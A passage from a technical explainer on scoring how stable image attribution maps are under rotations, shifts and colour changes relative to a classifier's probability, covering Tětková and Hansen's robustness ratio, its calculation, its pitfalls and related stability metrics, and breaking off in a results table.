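Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, repeated the procedure on images of barley and filled in some details. Together, the two studies give these steps:

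1. Keep only the photographs that the network classifies correctly. Tětková and Hansen drew 500 at random from ImageNet, and their main ResNet50 got 391 of them right.
2. For each augmentation, choose an interval of strengths, such as −18 to 18 degrees, so that the average probability of the correct class falls by about 10% at one end or both.
3. Divide the interval into equal steps and make one altered copy of the photograph for each step.
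4. Run every copy through the network. Record the probability of the correct class, and compute the attribution map for that same class.
5. For a geometric augmentation, apply the same change to the original photograph's map and mask every pixel that isn't visible in both photographs. For a colour augmentation, use the original map as it is.
6. Compare that map with the altered copy's map, using Pearson correlation and the top-1000 intersection.
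7. Plot the probability and each similarity against the strength, and join the points with straight lines. Shift each response curve up or down until it equals 1 at zero augmentation.
8. Measure the area under the curve as a share of a rectangle of height 1 over the same interval. This share is the robustness score.
9. Divide the map's robustness score by the probability's.

For a response curve $r(t)$ on an interval from $M$ to $N$, the last three steps are

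$$R = \frac{1}{N-M}\int_M^N \big[\,r(t) + 1 - r(0)\,\big]\,dt, \qquad S = \frac{R_{\text{map}}}{R_{\text{prob}}}$$

Tětková and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out misclassified images. They are more interested in cases where the network "knows" the answer, and altering a misclassified image may raise the probability of the correct class, which is a problem for the score. Correctly classified images can have a milder form of this problem. For example, brightening an underexposed image might raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.75, and the shifted curve would reach 1.05, above the top of the rectangle. The 2024 study avoids this by shifting the curve so that its highest point is at 1, wherever on the curve that point occurs.

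The shift doesn't change the similarity curves, because a map always matches itself at zero augmentation. For the probability, it means only the absolute drop counts. A photograph whose probability falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.80 at both ends of the interval scores 0.95, and so does one whose probability falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although the second has lost a third of its probability. Dividing by the starting value instead would give the second photograph 0.83. Tětková and Hansen did divide in their pixel-flipping test, arguing that fractions "better capture the relative decline", so it is a little odd that they subtract here.

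### The intervals

The right interval depends on the network and the images. The 2024 study used one network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection, in barley kernels and another to detect "skinned" kernels, which have lost part of their husk.

| Augmentation | ResNet50 on ImageNet | Barley, pink fusarium | Barley, skinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±95 | ±10 | ±20 |
| Hue | ±30 | ±5 | ±15 |
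| Saturation | ±70 | ±55 | ±50 |
| Rotation | ±18° | ±40° | ±8° |
| Scaling | 0.89 to 1.11 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Translation | ±6% | ±8% | ±4% |

The colour values are in the units of ImgAug, the software library Tětková and Hansen used to alter their photographs. A brightness change of 95 is more than a third of the full range from 0 to 255.

The rotation interval for pink fusarium is five times as wide as the one for skinned kernels, although Tětková and colleagues describe the intervals as close. The differences make some sense, because the experts who labelled the kernels identified pink fusarium by its pink markings. A network that had learned to do the same would be sensitive to small changes of hue but not very sensitive to the angle of the kernel. Anyone who applies the method to a new network should therefore find new intervals instead of copying the ImageNet column. Tětková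 and Hansen did reuse that column for a second ResNet50, which they had trained with fewer kinds of augmentation, to compare the two networks over the same changes.

The two studies also define the drop slightly differently. The 2023 study requires a fall of at least 10% of the starting probability, and the 2024 study requires a fall of 0.1. For a starting probability of 0.90, the resulting thresholds are nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.80, but for 0.50 they are 0.45 and 0.40.

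### A worked ratio

Suppose we rotate the Pomeranian by up to 18 degrees either way, and the probability of "pomeranian" falls in a straight line from 0.90 to 0.80 at both ends. Shifting the curve up by 0.10 makes it run from 1 at zero to 0.90 at the ends. Its average height is the robustness score:

$$R_{\text{prob}} = \frac{1 + 0.90}{2} = 0.95$$

Suppose the correlation between the maps is 1 at 0 degrees, 0.4 at 6 degrees and 0.2 at 18 degrees, and is the same for rotations in the other direction. Between 0 and 6 degrees the curve has an average height of 0.7, and between 6 and 18 degrees an average height of 0.3. The two halves of the interval are identical, so one is enough:

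$$R_{\text{map}} = \frac{6 \times 0.7 + 12 \times 0.3}{18} = \frac{7.8}{18} \approx 0.433$$

$$S = \frac{0.433}{0.95} \approx 0.46$$

Dividing changed the score only from 0.43 to 0.46, because the interval was chosen to keep the probability high.

$S$ depends on how finely we sample the curve. If we had measured the maps only at −18, 0 and 18 degrees, the straight lines would have run from 1 to 0.2, the map's score would be 0.6, and $S$ would be 0.63. Such coarse steps miss that most of the damage to this map happens in the first 6 degrees.

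The width of the interval matters just as much. If we stopped at 6 degrees, the map's score would be 0.7, the probability's score would be 0.98 and $S$ would be 0.71, although the network and the attribution method are the same. A ratio therefore means little unless it is reported with the interval and the number of steps.

### One ratio per photograph

A study of 391 photographs can either compute $S$ for each photograph and average the ratios, or average each robustness score across the photographs and then divide. If two photographs both have a map score of 0.4, but their probability scores are 1.0 and 0.5, their ratios are 0.4 and 0.8, which average to 0.6. Dividing the average map score by the average probability score instead gives 0.4/0.75, or 0.53. Averaging the ratios gives more weight to photographs whose probability fell sharply, because a small denominator makes the ratio large.

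Tětková and Hansen define $S$ as the quotient of the two areas but don't say whether they average over photographs before or after dividing. They very probably averaged the ratios of individual photographs, because they report standard errors over the 391 photographs and draw box plots of $S$, and both would normally require a separate ratio for each photograph. Their largest standard error, 0.007, would then correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.14 between photographs, so the ratio for a single photograph can differ from the average by a fair amount.

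The choice of photographs could also shift the average. In *robustness-of-explanations*, the code for the 2023 study, Tětková takes them from the validation set of ImageNet-mini, a smaller version of ImageNet. Repeating the work with photographs from the full ImageNet should give slightly different numbers.

### What the similarity measures leave out

Many attribution methods give each pixel three scores, one each for red, green and blue. To rank pixels, we have to combine the three into one. Tětková and colleagues list four ways to do this: the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value, and the root of the mean square. For a pixel with scores of 3, −3 and 0, these give 0, 3, 3 and 2.45. The last two discard the sign. If an augmentation flipped every score in a map from positive to negative, the largest absolute values would stay the same even though every mean would change sign.

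For two maps with pixel scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ and averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, the Pearson correlation is

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}$$

The correlation between two maps is 1 if one is a brighter or higher-contrast version of the other, because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, does not change it. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares networks' maps with records of where people look, also relies on the correlation depending only on the maps' spatial structure after centring. This makes it suitable for testing where the evidence is, but it would not detect a change that shrank every score to a tenth but kept the pattern.

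Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity used by Crabbé and van der Schaar, but computed after subtracting each map's mean. This subtraction can change the value considerably. For example, two unrelated maps with only positive scores, each with a standard deviation equal to its mean, have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of about 0. Results from the two studies are therefore not on the same scale.

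The top-1000 intersection, which Ghorbani and colleagues used in their attacks, suits users who care only about the most important pixels. It doesn't depend on the order of the top 1,000 pixels, the size of their scores, or changes in the rest of the map. A pixel therefore counts as lost if it slips from rank 1,000 to 1,001, but not if it slips from rank 1 to 999.

The two measures can disagree badly. For example, suppose a map of six pixels has scores of 100, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 before an augmentation and 100, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 after it. The Pearson correlation is 0.997, because the one huge score dominates the calculation. But only one pixel is in the top three both times, so the intersection is 0.33. Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates ranks instead of scores, is −0.14. Real maps can have a few extreme scores too, and Tětková and colleagues scale their pictures of maps by the 99th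 percentile to limit the effect of outliers. So the Pearson correlation can be high even when the scores of the ordinary pixels change a great deal.

Neither measure takes account of distance. If a sharp line of high scores along the dog's ear moves sideways by one pixel, it may count as completely lost, just as if it had moved to the far corner. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes, as its first test for any distance between explanations, that two maps marking different but nearby areas should count as close. It uses the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation, as earlier work did, and reports that two alternatives varied more when noise was added. Rank correlation also ignores distance, although broad patches do overlap when they are close together. The earth mover's distance, one of many measures in the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), does account for distance, because it measures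 how much score we would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other.

Chance agreement sets the floor for both measures. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, so two random sets of 1,000 have an expected overlap of

$$\frac{1000}{50{,}176} \approx 2\%$$

or about 20 pixels. The realistic floor is higher, since maps tend to concentrate on the object. If the dog fills a fifth of the frame and both maps keep their top 1,000 pixels inside it, the expected overlap is about 10% even when the maps are otherwise unrelated. Correlation has the same problem. Suppose both maps are zero outside the dog and have unrelated positive scores inside it, again with a standard deviation equal to the mean. Their correlation over the whole frame is 0.44, simply because both mark the dog. A correlation of 0.4 might therefore mean that the two maps agree on the object and nothing else. To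 find the actual floor, we could shuffle the scores within the dog's outline and compute the similarity again.

### Padding and masking

Rotating a square photograph pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves four empty triangles. Tětková and Hansen filled these with black, after preliminary experiments with other fillings showed negligible differences. They left the triangles out of the comparison, as step 5 requires, so the black pixels can't directly lower the correlation.

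However, the network still receives the black triangles, and their hard edges could alter its output and the map inside the shared area. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) reports that such corner artefacts hurt a network's performance, separately from the rotation. Its remedy is to black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame. If we also do this to the original photograph, every version has the same black border, so the border can't cause differences between them. This removes about 21% of each picture.

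The circle also keeps the set of pixels the same at every angle. Masking alone removes more of the picture as the angle grows. The two photographs share about 96% of the frame at 5 degrees and 88% at 18 degrees, so the points on a response curve describe slightly different sets of pixels. If the background in the corners had equally low attribution in both maps, leaving it out can change the correlation even when the map on the dog has not changed.

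For the top-1000 intersection, we should mask before picking the top pixels. Otherwise some of the original 1000 may lie in a corner that has left the frame, and we would count them as lost.

### What interpolation does to a noisy map

For most geometric augmentations, step 5 blends neighbouring scores in the original map, and this blending alone can lower the correlation.

Suppose neighbouring scores $X_1$ and $X_2$ in a map are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Shifting the map sideways by half a pixel replaces them with their average, which has a variance of $\sigma^2/2$ and a covariance of $\sigma^2/2$ with each of them. The correlation between the average and either one is

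$$\frac{\sigma^2/2}{\sigma \cdot \sigma/\sqrt2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71$$

A half-pixel shift along both axes averages four scores, which lowers the correlation to $1/\sqrt4 = 0.5$. So even if the attribution method gave every pixel of the shifted photograph exactly the score of the nearest pixel in the original, the measured similarity would be 0.71 for a half-pixel shift along one axis and 0.5 for a half-pixel shift along both.

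A rotation mixes all possible offsets, from pixels that land exactly on an old one to pixels that land halfway between four. With bilinear interpolation, the usual method, the nearest old pixel has an average weight of 9/16, and the squares of the four weights add up to 4/9 on average. For a map of independent scores, the correlation is then

$$\frac{9/16}{\sqrt{4/9}} = \frac{27}{32} \approx 0.84$$

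The interpolation loss appears almost at once. Rotating a map 224 pixels wide by one degree moves the pixels at its edge by about two places, which is enough to produce every offset. Larger angles don't add to the loss, so the response curve has a sudden step at its start.

Blending neighbouring scores changes smooth maps very little. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of $c$, the correlation between their average and either one is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.97 when $c$ is 0.9. The procedure thus favours smooth maps over noisy ones under rotation and scaling, regardless of the merits of the methods that produced them. The bias is limited, though. In the worked example, a correlation that dropped to 0.84 and stayed there would give $S$ a value of about 0.89, whereas Tětková and Hansen measured about 0.13 for Gradients under rotation, so blending the old map can't account for most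 of that drop. Rotation and scaling also blend the photograph, and this calculation doesn't cover how strongly a network's gradients react to that slight blur.

### Controls

We can measure the interpolation loss without a network. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) did this in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* by comparing the raw pixels of handwritten digits with those of rotated copies. They used CKA, a measure of whether a batch of images keeps the same pattern of similarities to one another. The loss was exactly zero at quarter turns. At other angles, it was about 0.0001 on a grid of 29 by 29 pixels and vanished on finer grids.

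Interpolation can introduce error, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. Schlesinger and colleagues also tested a network built to be equivariant, with a rotation of about 115 degrees. The direct error, which is the size of the mismatch relative to the size of the output, was 13%, and they attribute it to interpolation. CKA was still above 0.999. A study that uses Pearson correlation therefore needs to measure the loss from interpolation with Pearson correlation. One way is to apply the same rotation to an attribution map twice, once with blending and once by copying the nearest pixel, and correlate the two results. Both results come from the same attribution scores, so any correlation below 1 is due to resampling.

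Another control is to use changes that need no interpolation, such as the quarter turns that *REViT* (2026) illustrates with a small grid, or the whole-pixel shifts that *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) also counts as exact. Quarter turns are of limited use for photographs, because turning a dog on its side may well lower the probability by far more than 10%. Whole-pixel shifts are gentler. A translation of 6% is 13.44 pixels on a 224-pixel map, so we could shift by 13 pixels, then by 13.5, and compare the two similarities. The extra half pixel should barely change what the network uses, so a large gap between the similarities would suggest that interpolation is the cause.

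Copying the nearest pixel isn't a good solution for the photograph itself, because *Using and Abusing Equivariance* found that it also affected the network's performance. *Steerable Partial Differential Operators for Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) instead rotates a large version of the image and then shrinks it, which keeps the artefacts small. This would often be possible for ImageNet photographs, since they are usually larger than the version the network receives.

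Finally, we can smooth both maps equally before comparing them. Averaging the scores over windows five pixels wide raises the correlation after a half-pixel sideways shift from 0.71 to 0.95, even for a map of independent scores. As a side effect, smoothing makes any two maps with the same rough outline look more alike. Brightness changes involve no interpolation, so smoothing the brightness maps in the same way would indicate roughly how large this side effect is. If smoothing raised the similarity much more under rotation than under brightness changes, interpolation would be the likely reason.

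## Why divide by the model's robustness?

An attribution map describes a network, so a faithful map should change when the network's behaviour changes. Suppose two networks both give the upright Pomeranian a probability of 0.90. After a 10-degree rotation, the first still gives 0.90 and the second gives 0.50. For both networks, the new map has a correlation of 0.6 with the rotated original map. Some of the change in the second network's map may correctly reflect its drop in probability, but raw map stability counts all of the change against the attribution method and gives it the same score on both networks. Tětková and Hansen therefore divide by the probability's robustness score, and call the result a score "relative to classification certainty".

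Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) had already made a similar argument in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They object that the usual stability measure relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way on similar inputs, which is true of smooth or robust models but often false of others. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies, since it should represent that behaviour.

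How closely a map should follow the model may depend on what the map is for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, imagine a classifier that relies on both the object and background noise, with the noise mattering only for some pictures. Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the noise, while someone learning about the subject of the pictures needs the features that the model uses consistently. They suggest that explanations for the second purpose may have to be more robust than the model, in which case a ratio of 1 would be too low a target.

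### Networks react to small changes too

The argument matters in practice because ordinary networks react to everyday changes. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, simulated a slight turn of the camera by cutting a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel photograph and then moving the cut by one pixel. A random one-pixel move changed a ResNet50's label in 5.5% of cases. The worst one-pixel move for each photograph changed the label for about 14% of photographs with the ResNet50, and about 7% with DINOv2, a more recent network trained on a very large collection of images. At a shift size of 9 pixels, the worst-case figure for the ResNet50 was 30%. Tětková and Hansen shifted photographs by up to 13 pixels, but they kept only correctly classified ones, whose labels are probably harder to change.

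Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have a similar weakness. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 altered versions of each picture, using small shifts, padding, cropping, rescaling, 30-degree rotations and overlaid text. Across five open models, 4% to 9% of the altered versions changed the answer. Roughly a third of the pictures had at least one changed answer, although testing 27 versions of each makes that more likely. Shifts of up to 16 pixels changed the answer at least once for 19% of pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, two commercial models since replaced by newer ones. In one example, a model correctly identified two monarch butterflies in a picture, but answered that they weren't there after a two-pixel shift. Its probability changed substantially, so this was not a borderline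 case.

How strongly a model reacts depends on the augmentation. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found that severe darkening lowered the accuracy of newer open models on one benchmark by only 1.6 percentage points, while a mild "glass blur", which displaces pixels locally, lowered it by 8.1. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), a design change made convolutional networks much more robust to shifts, but not to rotation or scaling.

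A model's robustness also depends on the pictures. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), vision-language models handled rotation well for photographs and worst for symbolic sketches. Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence in an answer and the answer's stability under visual changes. A network would therefore appear robust in a study that used easy photographs, so comparing attribution maps across networks, augmentations or datasets requires some way to allow for such differences.

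### Dividing by the change in the input

The older approach divides by how much the picture changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the altered picture $x'$, within a small distance of the original $x$, that makes this ratio largest:

$$L(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

This is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. A value of 5 means that, in that neighbourhood, the map moves at most five times as far as the picture does. The true maximum is hard to find, so it was estimated with a search that tried up to 200 altered inputs for most methods.

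The search found an altered photograph of a bull mastiff that looks the same as the original. A ResNet gave the two versions probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their Gradients maps were remarkably different. Because the probability hardly changed, leaving the model out of the formula does no harm here. It would be a problem for the butterflies, because the formula would not account for a large change in the model's output.

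The formula also depends on the units of the map. Multiplying every attribution score by 10 multiplies $L$ by 10, although the picture of the map looks the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of $L$ is ideal and use it only to compare methods, but even such comparisons can mislead when methods produce scores of different sizes. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, a variant of Integrated Gradients that blurs the picture had an $L$ of 0.0078 on ResNet101, and another variant, IDGI, had 0.0004. When the same study divided the change in each map by the map's size and the change in each picture by the picture's size, the order reversed, with 12.5 for the blurring variant and 18.7 for IDGI.

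### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal and colleagues therefore use relative changes in the map, and offer three denominators. All three measures have the form

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\big\lVert \big(e(x) - e(x')\big)/e(x)\big\rVert_p}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs that keep the predicted class, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ is a measure of length, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

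| Measure | Denominator $D(x,x')$ |
|---|---|
| Relative input stability | $\lVert (x-x')/x\rVert_p$, the relative change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | $\lVert (\mathcal{L}_x-\mathcal{L}_{x'})/\mathcal{L}_x\rVert_p$, the relative change in an inner layer's activations |
| Relative output stability | $\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_p$, the change in the raw class scores |

Despite their names, all three measure instability, so a high value is bad.

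A toy example illustrates the inner-layer version. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on the "circles" dataset, a standard set of points in two rings, and moved some test points slightly. The network still assigned every moved point to its original class, but for some of them the inner activations were far from those of the original point and close to those of the other class. The network had computed the same answer differently, which could not be seen from the input or the predicted class.

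The three measures are mathematically related. If an inner layer can move at most $L_1$ times as far as the input, then the map's change per unit of input is at most $L_1$ times its change per unit of that layer. After adjusting for the relative scales, Agarwal and colleagues get

$$\text{RIS} < \lambda_1 L_1 \times \text{RRS}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{\lVert \mathcal{L}_x\rVert_p}{\lVert x\rVert_p}$$

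where RIS and RRS are relative input and representation stability. A similar bound links representation stability to output stability. A map can therefore be unstable relative to the input simply because the network amplifies small changes ($L_1$ is large), even if it follows the network's inner activations closely.

Their experiments used tables of credit records, bail decisions and incomes instead of images. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, altered each of 100 test cases 50 times, and compared seven explanation methods, including a control that assigned importance at random. None was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable relative to the model's activations and outputs, by 12.7% on average. This result may not carry over to photographs. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients*,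 SmoothGrad had the worst relative input stability of six methods on ResNet101, although this measure differs from the two on which it did well.

The element-by-element division in the numerator is also awkward for images. A rise in a pixel's score from 0.001 to 0.002 is a 100% change, the same as a rise from 5 to 10, and the relative change is undefined for a pixel that starts at zero. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* avoids most of these problems by dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the whole map.

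These measures also use the worst case, whereas $S$ averages over an interval. If a map is stable at every angle except 7 degrees, the average hardly changes but the maximum can be very large. The worst case is the right choice when the concern is an attacker. For ordinary photographs the average is probably more informative, partly because testing more alterations can raise an estimated maximum but never lower it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) also uses an average. Its perturbation score is based on the expected change in the explanation under small random noise, with 1 meaning no change. The score doesn't divide by any change in the model.

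### Dividing changes and dividing stabilities

Relative output stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, so it becomes very large when the output barely changes. *From Movements to Metrics* (Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen, 2024) used a version based on probabilities to test explanations of a network that recognises human activities from joint positions. The values were on the order of $10^7$ because the network's probabilities hardly changed even when the joints moved a long way.

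$S$ avoids this problem because it divides one stability by another. The rotated Pomeranian in the previous section's worked example had a map score of 0.433 and a probability score of 0.95, so the average changes were 0.567 and 0.05, with a ratio of 11.3. If the probability score had been 0.99, the ratio of changes would have risen to 56.7, but $S$ would have fallen only from 0.46 to 0.44.

This makes $S$ well behaved, but also means that $S$ hardly depends on the model when the model is fairly robust. A network that loses an average of 0.05 in probability has reacted five times as much as one that loses 0.01. If a faithful map should change in proportion to the model's reaction, the first network's maps should also change five times as much, yet the difference between the two networks barely affects $S$.

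Saxena and colleagues guard against a small denominator. They divide each drop in accuracy by the model's "visual gain", the accuracy it loses when it doesn't see the picture at all, and first check that this gain is above 7 percentage points for every model and benchmark. Dividing by it still has a large effect. One model's worst drop was 26.3 points on a benchmark where its visual gain was 48.2, a relative error of 55%. On another benchmark, its worst drop was only 7.4 points, but its visual gain was 7.1, so the relative error was 104%.

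Another option is to skip the division and compare maps only where the model's output barely changes. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on connected devices, makes ten slightly altered copies of each record, keeps only those with the same predicted class and a similar confidence, and measures how much the explanation changes. For photographs, we could use only angles where the probability stays within, say, 0.02 of its original value. Any change in the map would then be hard to explain by a change in the probability. However, fragile photographs would contribute only small angles, so the comparison would mix different amounts of rotation.

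### Maps that fail to change

$S$ captures only half of the argument for dividing. If a faithful map should change when the model's behaviour changes, a map that doesn't change when the probability collapses is a bad sign. But an unchanged map always has a robustness score of 1, so $S$ rises as the probability score falls.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, require both halves. A map should change when the prediction changes substantially, which they call sensitivity, and stay consistent when the prediction doesn't change, which they call robustness. Their prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) takes a set of images, measures how much the prediction and the map changed for each, and correlates the two:

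$$\text{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}_i\big[\,D(p_i, p_i'),\; D(m_i, m_i')\,\big]$$

Here $p_i$ and $m_i$ are the prediction and the map for image $i$, the primed versions are those for the altered image, and $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different. A PSC of 1 means that, across images, the change in the map increases linearly with the change in the prediction.

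They tested seven attribution methods on chest X-rays with two convolutional networks. In the sensitivity test, they used optimisation to search for tiny alterations that would reverse the prediction but preserve the map. These alterations lowered the networks' AUC (the chance that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.88 to 0.05 or less, while the maps stayed similar and PSC was at most 0.26. In one X-ray, the predicted probability of a collapsed lung area fell from 67.1% to 2% with little change in the maps. In the robustness test, they used optimisation to preserve the predictions while moving the maps towards a square in the top right corner. AUC stayed at 0.88, the maps changed greatly, and PSC was at most 0.13.

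We can infer little about everyday changes from these low values, because Zhang and colleagues chose the alterations to separate the map from the prediction. In the robustness test the predictions hardly varied, and a correlation with a nearly constant quantity tends to be close to zero. The measure would work for augmentations, though. We could rotate 391 photographs by 10 degrees and correlate the fall in probability with the change in the map. If attribution maps change because the network's output changes, the photographs with the biggest falls should also have the biggest map changes.

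PSC can't replace $S$ because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. If the predicted probabilities for three photographs fall by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and their maps change by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is 1 even though the maps change a great deal while the predictions barely change. A study could sensibly use both.

Infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as a standard metric, compares the map with the model's reaction by subtraction:

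$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The attribution scores $\phi$ predict how far the output will fall when we subtract a change $I$ from the picture, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. Infidelity uses only the original picture's map, so it can't replace a test of stability. It is also a poor fit for rotation, which changes nearly every pixel at once, because the combined effect is hard to predict by adding up separate pixel effects.

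Ideally, we would split each change in a map into a part that reflects the model and a part that the attribution method adds. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* attempts this for its own method. Like Integrated Gradients, the method follows a path from a baseline to the picture. At each step it divides the change in the network's output among the pixels, using weights $w_i$ that it computes from the gradients. If $\dot f$ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, a small alteration of the picture changes pixel $i$'s score by about

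$$\int_0^1 w_i\,\Delta\dot f\,dt \;+\; \int_0^1 \Delta w_i\,\dot f\,dt$$

The first term comes from the change in the output, and the study treats its upper bound as the change that a faithful method should reflect. The second term comes from the change in the weights. The ratio of the two upper bounds describes how much the weights add, but it depends on constants that researchers generally can't compute for deep networks. The two terms also don't fully separate the model's effect from the method's, because the weights depend on the network's gradients. The study accepts that both terms are informative.

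### Where the division makes a difference

For a given photograph and augmentation, every attribution method has the same denominator, because the network's probability doesn't depend on which method we use to explain it. If one method's map score is twice another's, its $S$ is also twice as large. Dividing therefore can't change which method is more stable on that photograph.

Averaging the ratios over photographs can change which method ranks higher, but only when the methods are nearly tied. Suppose two photographs have probability scores of 1.0 and 0.9. Method A has map scores of 0.50 on both, and method B has 0.40 and 0.595. A has the higher average map score, 0.500 to 0.4975, but B has the higher average ratio, 0.531 to 0.528. Anyone who only wants to choose a method for one network could therefore skip the division.

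Comparing networks or augmentations is a better reason to divide, but the choice of interval usually accounts for most of the difference in robustness. Tětková and Hansen set each interval by a 10% fall in probability, so more robust networks get wider intervals. The denominators should then be close to 1 for fragile and robust networks alike, and dividing by them changes little.

We can also keep the interval the same for both networks, as Tětková and Hansen did for their two ResNet50s. Division can then matter more. For example, if two networks both have a map score of 0.40 under rotations of up to 18 degrees, but their probability scores are 0.95 and 0.80, their ratios are 0.42 and 0.50. With a fixed interval, we compare the networks under the same rotations, while with adapted intervals we compare them under rotations that damage their predictions about equally.

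The 10% rule also puts a ceiling on $S$. A map's robustness score can't exceed 1, so $S$ can't exceed 1 divided by the probability's score. In the worked example, where the probability fell by 0.10 at both ends of the interval, that score was 0.95, so

$$S_{\max} = \frac{1}{0.95} \approx 1.05$$

The ceiling is about 1.03 if the probability falls at only one end, and about 1.11 if it drops by 0.10 almost immediately and stays there. The highest average that Tětková and Hansen report for their main network is 1.053, for one form of LRP under changes of hue. Since that form's map score was at most 1, the typical probability score under these changes must have been about 0.95 or lower.

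An average $S$ can therefore fall far below 1 but rise only slightly above it, however stable the maps are. Single photographs can go higher. If a photograph's probability drops sharply and its probability score is 0.60, its $S$ can be at most 1.67.

### Two different scales

Dividing one score by the other assumes that a probability and a correlation are comparable, but a fall of 0.1 in probability has no natural equivalent in correlation. We could just as reasonably have used the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one map that a linear function of the other accounts for. In the worked example, correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 would become 0.16 and 0.04, and $S$ would fall from 0.46 to 0.27 for the same maps. An $S$ of 1 is therefore a convention, meaning that the two curves have the same normalised area, not that the map and the prediction are equally reliable.

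The lowest possible probability score also depends on the photograph's starting probability. Because the procedure shifts the probability curve up to 1 at zero augmentation, a photograph that starts at 0.30 can never score below 0.70, even if its probability drops to zero, while one that starts at 0.90 can score as low as 0.10. The similarity of the maps has no such minimum, so photographs that the network was unsure about can give a low $S$ partly for this reason.

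At the other extreme, softmax can hide large changes in the raw scores. The quantity to watch is the log-odds of the correct class $c$, which compares its raw score with those of all the other classes together:

$$\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c} = S_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c}\exp S_k$$

(Here $S_c$ is a raw class score, not the robustness ratio.) If one network's log-odds fall from 10 to 6, its probability falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9975. If another's fall from 2 to −2, its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The first network would look almost perfectly robust, although its evidence for the class weakened as much as the second's.

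This probably affected Tětková and Hansen less than it would many others. They trained their ResNet50s with label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class at about 0.9 instead of 1, and with mixup and CutMix, which combine pictures and their labels. All three discourage probabilities very close to 1. A network trained without them could keep its probability high under much stronger augmentations. The 10% rule would then give it wider intervals, so its maps would have to withstand larger changes, and its $S$ could be lower even if the attribution method worked equally well on both networks. A second robustness score computed from the log-odds would show whether this had happened, although it would need its own normalisation because log-odds have no upper limit.

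### Reporting both scores

An $S$ of 0.50 could come from a map score of 0.475 and a probability score of 0.95, or from 0.40 and 0.80. In the second case both the map and the prediction are less stable, and a user might reasonably trust neither. Tětková and Hansen's main results list $S$ without the two scores, so we can only put a limit on the denominator for hue. Saxena and colleagues print each model's visual gain next to its average relative error, so a reader can see when a small denominator has inflated a result.

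The same practice would suit attribution maps, with the interval and the ratio reported in columns next to the two robustness scores. For a single network, the ratio adds little to the map's score and the interval. For several networks, the probability score is essential because it shows whether the augmentations that changed their maps affected their predicted probabilities to a similar degree.

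## What have the measurements found?

Tětková and Hansen computed 48 robustness ratios for their main ResNet50, one for each combination of eight attribution methods and six augmentations. In 42 of the 48, the map was less stable than the prediction. They computed every ratio on the same 391 photographs, the ones the network classified correctly from a random sample of 500. That is 78%, close to the network's 80.3% accuracy on the full ImageNet validation set, so the sample was about as difficult as the full set.

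### The ImageNet results

These are the ratios when Pearson correlation measures the similarity of the maps, starting with the method that was most stable under rotation:

| Method | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Translation | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.028 | 0.994 | 1.005 | 0.875 | 0.819 | 0.866 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 1.053 | 1.038 | 0.923 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.834 |
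| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 1.006 | 0.972 | 0.662 | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.722 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.632 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.512 |
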